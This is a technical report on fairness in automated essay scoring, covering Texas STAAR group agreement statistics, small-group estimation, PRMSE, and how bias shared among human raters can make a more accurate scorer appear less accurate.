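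Rescoring could create a group difference of its own. Since scores can only rise, students whose families or schools request reviews more often will gain more from chance disagreements. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported a $50 fee for families who request a review. Since December 2025, starting with its high school tests, Texas has automatically rescored the essays of students one point below the next performance level, so these students depend less on requests (Texas Education Agency, *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*). A 2025 law requires such rescoring from the 2027–28 school year.

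Changes in scores over time are no easier to interpret. More students received zeros when the engine was introduced in December 2023, but the state pointed to the large number of students retaking the test and to a new rubric that allowed zeros for incoherent answers. The Texas Tribune's *After six years of low scores for students learning English* (2024) found that fewer students passed the speaking part of a separate Texas test for English learners after the state redesigned it and introduced automated scoring. Because both changes happened together, the fall can't be attributed to the engine.

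### Agreement by student group in Texas

Texas does publish a direct comparison. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million written answers, of which people scored 28.2%. The state sends answers to people for three reasons: random selection, unusual content, or low confidence, when a statistical model predicts that the engine's score is less likely to match a human one. Because the random sample has scores from both people and the engine, it allows a fair comparison of the two. It includes about 288,000 essays on eight questions. Essays have separate scores for ideas (0 to 6) and for language conventions (0 to 4):

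| Student group | QWK, ideas | SMD, ideas | QWK, conventions | SMD, conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.88 | +0.03 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Latino | 0.88 | +0.03 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| White | 0.87 | +0.02 | 0.82 | −0.03 |
| Economically disadvantaged | 0.88 | +0.03 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Emergent bilingual | 0.87 | +0.04 | 0.82 | +0.01 |

The SMDs here are machine minus human, the reverse of the agency's convention. Emergent bilingual is the Texas term for English learners. All the differences are far below the 0.15 limit, and agreement is almost the same in every group. On one short-answer question, the engine missed the agency's target for boys and for emergent bilingual students because it matched human scores less often than two human raters matched each other.

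Some individual questions show somewhat larger differences than the average over eight questions. On the grade 9 essay, the engine's conventions scores were 0.13 standard deviations below the raters' for white students but only 0.04 below for emergent bilingual students. On every essay question from grade 3 to grade 9, the engine's conventions scores relative to the raters' were higher for emergent bilingual students than for white students, by 0.01 to 0.09 standard deviations. Shrinkage would produce this pattern if emergent bilingual students scored lower on average.

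Shrinkage can also hide a bias in the other direction, as it partly did on the speaking test that Loukina and colleagues studied. The agency doesn't compare students with equal human scores, so its table can't rule this out. It has the data to do so, because two people read every essay in the sample, as a correction for rater error requires.

Before calculating agreement, the agency also removed the essays that the engine gives a zero without human reading. An essay gets this zero if it is blank, refuses the task, has eight words or fewer, mostly copies the passage or is mainly in Spanish. These made up about 10% of all essays, and around 15% in grade 3. If English learners copy from the passage more often, the table would not show any unfairness in the copying rule. The table also has no row for Asian students, whom GPT-4o under-scored more than other groups in an ETS audit.

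Routing low-confidence essays to human raters catches many poor engine scores. On these essays, QWK between the engine and human raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. On the grade 9 question, the engine's conventions scores for them averaged 1.83, while the human scores, which the students received, averaged 2.27. Routing reduces group gaps only if the essays that the engine scores wrongly because of a group's writing style also have low confidence ratings. The agency does not break down the routed essays by group.

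### Estimating gaps for small groups

Texas can measure these differences precisely because every group in the table wrote at least 3,600 of the sampled essays on each question, which gives an SMD a standard error of about 0.01. Few programs have so much data. With 100 writers in a group and a standard error of 0.06, an unbiased scorer has a 10% chance of exceeding the 0.10 limit. If the errors are independent, a program that checks ten such groups has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. A real gap of 0.15 would be missed 20% of the time.

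*An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring*, which appeared online in December 2025, combines empirical Bayes estimation with loss functions. In the usual form of empirical Bayes, the analyst first uses all the groups to estimate how widely real gaps vary. If they centre on zero with a standard deviation of τ, and a group's measured gap has a standard error of s, the best estimate of its real gap is

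measured gap × τ² / (τ² + s²)

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the measured gap is 0.15. For a group of 100 writers, the multiplier is 0.41 and the estimate is 0.06. For a group of 2,500, the standard error is only 0.012, the multiplier is 0.95 and the estimate is 0.14.

A loss function then turns the estimate into a decision by giving a weight to each kind of mistake. In the example, the probability that the real gap exceeds 0.10 is about 16% for the small group and over 99% for the large one. If missing a real gap is as bad as a false alarm, the program should investigate only the large group. If a miss is ten times as bad, it should investigate both. A program that uses a fixed cut-off of 0.10 also makes a judgement about how bad each mistake is, but doesn't state it.

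The method works less well for a small group that is unlike the others. Suppose a scorer overscores one group by 0.5, as might happen if its members use memorised passages, but the sample includes only 25 of them. With τ still at 0.05, a measured gap of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.07, and the estimated probability that the real gap exceeds 0.10 is only 29%. A program that treated the two mistakes as equally serious would take no action. Merging the group with larger ones would not help, since a combined figure for all Chinese speakers or all Asian test-takers would have diluted the e-rater difference. Collecting more essays from the group, or combining several test dates, would reduce the noise without assuming that the group resembles the others.

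*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses ordinary confidence intervals for large groups and Bayesian intervals for small ones, such as those defined by several attributes at once. The two kinds of interval converge as data accumulate. The paper measures statistical parity, which is mostly not the goal in essay testing, but reporting an interval would also suit machine-human differences. For the group of 100 with a measured gap of 0.15, an ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.27, so the data are compatible with either a negligible gap or one well above the limit.

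## What happens when the human scores are themselves biased

Better statistics for small groups give a more precise estimate of the difference between machine and human scores, but they still assume that the raters' average is correct. If raters mark one group's essays lower than the essays deserve, a scorer that doesn't repeat their mistake will agree with them less, even though its scores are more accurate.

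### A correct scorer that agrees less

Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, write equally well, and essay quality has a variance of 1 in each group. Raters mark B's essays 0.4 points too low on average, and random rater error adds a variance of 0.25. One automated scorer gives each essay the average score raters would give it, including the 0.4-point deduction for group B. It differs from a single human rating only by random error, so its mean squared error (MSE) against that rating is 0.25. Another scorer gives each essay the score its quality deserves. Its MSE is also 0.25 for group A but 0.25 + 0.4² = 0.41 for group B, or 0.33 overall.

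| | Copies the raters | Gives true quality |
|---|---|---|
| MSE against the raters | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| QWK with the raters | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| SMD for group B | 0 | +0.35 |
| MSE against quality | 0.08 | 0 |

The scorer that makes no error about quality does worse on both measures of agreement. The usual SMD screen would also flag it for overscoring group B and would pass the scorer that underscores that group.

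Half of the extra disagreement comes from the overall level of the scores, because the correct scorer averages 0.2 points more than the raters. Subtracting 0.2 from every score lowers its MSE to 0.29 and still leaves no gap between the groups. Correcting the group difference therefore adds 0.04 to the MSE, by the same formula as removing a raw gap. It would add 0.018 if group B made up 13% of the writers, as second-language learners do in ASAP 2.0. But equal averages are the right target here, because rater bias causes the whole gap in the human scores.

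A scorer can copy the bias only if it can distinguish group B's essays from the others. If the text held no trace of the writer's group, the scorer that best matched the raters would give every essay its true quality minus 0.2, with an MSE of 0.29. As a model gets better at detecting B's style, its MSE can fall from 0.29 towards 0.25, so its agreement with the raters improves even as it underscores B by a larger margin.

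### What true-score methods remove

Averaging over many readings removes random rater error, which changes from one reading to the next, but it doesn't remove bias that raters share. Johnson and McCaffrey point out that a few biased raters look much like random error if most raters are unbiased and raters receive essays at random. For example, if one rater in ten marks group B 0.4 points too low, the group's average falls by only 0.04 points.

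The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) corrects for random error by comparing the machine with the true score:

PRMSE = 1 − (MSE against the true score) / (variance of true scores)

Nobody observes true scores, but a program can estimate their variance and the MSE against them from essays that two people have rated. Half the average squared difference between the two ratings estimates the variance of random rater error. Subtracting this estimate from the MSE against single ratings gives the MSE against true scores, and subtracting it from the variance of the human scores gives the variance of true scores.

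In the example, the scorer that copies the raters has an MSE of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 against the true score, so its PRMSE is 1. The scorer that gives true quality has an MSE of 0.33 − 0.25 = 0.08. With a true-score variance of 1.04, its PRMSE is 1 − 0.08/1.04 = 0.92. The correction removes the random error, but the biased scorer still ranks higher. Both raters deduct 0.4 from a B essay, so the deduction cancels out of the difference between their ratings and stays in the true score.

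PRMSE corrects well for inconsistency among raters. In *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020) simulated 10,000 answers and 200 raters, with correlations between raters ranging from 0.40 to 0.80. A scorer that explained 80% of the variance in the correct scores appeared to explain between 43% and 71% when judged against the average of two raters, depending on how consistent the raters were. PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. They recommend at least 1,000 double-scored answers to estimate rater error reliably, though 500 may be enough if raters correlate above 0.65. Averaging the ratings of up to 50 raters also brought the estimates close to the correct value. Both results assume that rater errors average zero. If raters share a bias, averaging 50 ratings would not remove it.

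High agreement between raters doesn't rule out bias either, since two raters with the same bias can agree as well as two with none. Yet the journal editorial *Rater effects* says the standard approach to rater problems is based on agreement and reliability indices. According to LaFlair and colleagues, the first automated writing grader for the Duolingo English Test, an online language test, had a kappa of 0.82 with the average human grade, compared with 0.79 between human graders. Averaging reduces random error, so this result is plausible whether or not the human graders share a bias.

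### Measurement bias and algorithmic bias

The total error in a machine score has two parts:

machine score − quality = (machine score − true score) + (true score − quality)

The scoring engine introduces algorithmic bias, which is a group difference in how far machine scores depart from true scores. Measurement bias is already in the human ratings and is a group difference in how far true scores depart from essay quality. In the example, the scorer that copies the raters has no algorithmic bias but passes on the full measurement bias of −0.4 against group B. The correct scorer has an algorithmic bias of +0.4, which cancels the measurement bias.

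Researchers classify these errors in different ways. *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* (Tay, Woo and colleagues, 2022) describes "algorithm-training bias", which can arise when a model's features relate differently to the ground truth in different groups. If the ground truth is a set of biased ratings, that difference can come from how raters treat a feature in each group's essays rather than from how the groups write.

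Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022), in *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, proposed a test that uses a weighted sum of human and machine scores to summarise the information both give about the true score. Like PRMSE, this corrects for random rater error. But the true score is still an average of human ratings, so we need another kind of evidence to establish whether that average is fair.

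Johnson and McCaffrey built a simple scoring engine from two-letter sequences and applied it to about 16,200 middle-school answers that compared two positions, scored on a four-point scale. Among students with equal true scores, the engine gave Asian students 0.22 points more than American Indian and Alaska Native students. Asian students more often repeated words from the question, such as "persuasive", and the letter pairs in those words raised the engine's scores. A penalty strong enough to remove much of the unfairness lowered PRMSE from 0.62 to about 0.60.

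That 0.22 includes only algorithmic bias, because the method assumes that the raters are fair. If raters had also marked American Indian students 0.1 points too low for the quality of their answers, the full disadvantage would have been 0.32, but the method would still have reported 0.22. Johnson and McCaffrey say that programs must check the human scores before using the method.

### Dropping suspect ratings from the training set

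Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018), in *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, tested whether agreement with ordinary raters and with better ones can move in opposite directions. They used 1,840 essays that Brazilian high-school students wrote as part of a national exam. Each essay had a score from one rater and a comment from that rater justifying it.

Amorim and colleagues measured how close each comment was to five lists of subjective expressions, including words of sentiment and intensifiers such as "absolutely". They grouped the essays by how far the machine and the rater disagreed, found the typical comment for each group, and removed the training essays whose comments were least typical. They then tested the models on ordinary ratings and on 50 separate essays that three linguists with doctoral-level training had scored, with unlimited time and instructions to be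 impartial. These are the QWK results for their best model, a small neural network:

| Training essays removed | Ordinary ratings | Expert ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.446 | 0.521 |
| 10% | 0.393 | 0.544 |
| 30% | 0.386 | 0.571 |
| 50% | 0.382 | 0.560 |

A developer with only the ordinary ratings would have rejected a change that appears to have improved the scorer. The other four model types show the same pattern.

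The evidence is suggestive at best. With 50 essays, a QWK near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.1, twice the size of the gain. Testing every version on the same 50 essays makes the comparison more precise, but it also makes the five models' results far from independent. The experts gave each of these essays similar scores, so the essays may have been unusually easy to score. The study also has no information about writers' groups. A rater who writes "unfortunately" may be careless or irritable without being prejudiced against anyone, and removing such ratings would not necessarily narrow a group gap.

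### Do raters mark by identity or dialect?

In some experiments, raters score the same essay but are told different things about the writer, such as the writer's name. In others, they score versions of an essay that have the same content but different language, such as a different dialect. The second design matters more for automated scoring, because a model that receives only the text can reproduce raters' reactions to dialect but not their reactions to a name.

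In *Mainstream Teacher Candidates' Perspectives on ESL Writing*, Kang and Veitch (2017) asked 163 trainee teachers to score the same essay, and led them to believe that the writer's first language was either Chinese or Spanish. The supposed language had no significant effect on overall scores, but it changed the kinds of comments the trainees made. If individual raters varied as much as in the example, with a variance of 0.25, a study of this size would almost certainly detect a difference of 0.4 points but would miss a difference of 0.1 points about three times in four. The study also compared two groups of second-language writers with each other, so it could not detect a bias against both.

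In *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, Johnson and VanBrackle (2012) studied raters for a writing exam that Georgia required of college students. The raters were trained to weigh style, vocabulary, mechanics, content and development equally. They scored essays that were identical except for eight kinds of errors, some typical of African American English, some of second-language writers and some of standard American English. The raters discriminated against the African American English errors. Johnson and VanBrackle measured this with odds ratios, which do not convert directly into a shift in average score like the 0.4 in the example. Whether the whole effect counts as bias depends on the rubric, since a rater may reasonably deduct more for an error that makes a sentence harder to follow.

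Lindsey and Crusan's *How Faculty Attitudes and Expectations toward Student Nationality Affect Writing Assessment* summarises earlier research in which university teachers also tended to mark non-native writers more severely than native writers who made similar errors. The difference may be greatest when teachers give a single overall score, the kind used in PERSUADE and ASAP 2.0.

These studies make it credible that raters share biases, but they do not provide a number that a developer could use to correct current scores. The raters were trainee teachers, university staff or readers for one state's exam, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either design with the raters and rubrics used for the current public essay collections.

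### When any disagreement could be a correction

Defenders of human scores can reasonably object that if developers may explain a loss of agreement as a correction of rater bias, they can excuse any scorer that favours a group. In the worked example, suppose instead that the raters are right and group B's essays really are 0.4 points weaker. The distribution of human scores is the same as before, and so are each scorer's MSE, QWK and PRMSE. But now the scorer that copies the raters measures quality without error, while the one that raises B's scores has an MSE of 0.08 against quality. Developers therefore cannot tell from the scores alone whether the raters are biased.

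When a machine and a human rater disagree, the machine's score may sometimes be the better one. *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring*, from the Center for Assessment, describes a rater who overlooks a required part of the answer because they share the writer's beliefs or are impressed by something the scoring rules did not ask for. A machine could avoid this mistake. But the article also calls high-quality human scores a necessary condition for evaluating machine scores, and a developer still needs evidence that a particular disagreement comes from such a mistake.

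### Outside measures of writing quality

Researchers can tell the two situations apart by comparing A and B writers with the same human score on an outside measure that does not share the raters' bias. If raters have marked B too low, the B writers should do better on that measure. In the example, the variance of quality is 1 and the variance of rater error is 0.25, so expected quality rises by 0.8 points for each point of human score.

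| Situation | B minus A on the outside measure, at equal human scores |
|---|---|
| Raters mark B 0.4 too low, outside measure is fair | +0.32 |
| Raters mark B 0.4 too low, outside measure has half that bias | +0.12 |
| Raters mark B 0.4 too low, outside measure has the same bias | −0.08 |
| Raters are right, B's writing is 0.4 weaker, outside measure is fair | −0.08 |

The small negative values are the usual effect of random rater error on comparisons at equal human scores. An outside measure that fully shares the raters' bias can't detect it, because the result is the same as it would be with fair raters. The +0.32 also shows a weakness in matched-pair training. Fan and Yun's method treats essays with equal human scores as equally good, so with these raters it would pair B essays with weaker A essays.

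Expert re-rating stays closest to the skill that the test measures. Programs already mix expert-scored essays, called validity responses, into raters' work, and Measurement Incorporated describes them as an external reference for rater accuracy. A program could use the same essays to check for group bias, but it would need about 520 from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.1 points. This assumes that three experts read each essay and are as consistent as the raters in the example. Experts may also share the raters' view of what good writing sounds like. WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* argues that training raters to match a validity set is not enough, and that the people who write the rubrics should be trained too.

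Other tests can avoid human judgement, for example by using multiple-choice questions on reading or grammar. Kwako and colleagues took this approach when they compared speaking scores among students matched on the other parts of a language test. The differences between language groups were larger for older students and for questions that called for longer answers. Raters hear more of a student's accent in a longer answer, but real differences in fluency are also easier to notice. Kwako and colleagues list differences in school curricula and in opportunities for conversation as other possible causes. Comparing essay scores this way would have the same problem, because a student who learned English mainly from books may read much better than they write.

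Students' later results are a useful check because they are what the score is supposed to predict. Williamson and colleagues (2012) already ask developers to check whether machine scores predict an external criterion equally well in each group, but Johnson and McCaffrey note that the framework sets a numerical target only for the SMD. *Evaluating validity and bias for hand-calculated and automated written expression curriculum-based measurement* (Matta et al., 2022) compared hand-calculated and automated scores for 609 pupils' short writing samples with the pupils' later results on standardised writing tests. The study found no evidence of bias between African American and Hispanic students, but it did not include white students in the comparison, so a bias that affected both groups equally would not have appeared.

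Later teachers and examiners may react to dialect as the original raters did, which is the case in the table where the outside measure has the same bias. College grades also depend on attendance and choice of course, and exist only for students who enrolled. A correction is therefore easier to defend when measures with different weaknesses support it. If expert readers and a multiple-choice language test both place group B above its human scores by a similar amount, a single shared error is unlikely to explain the difference.
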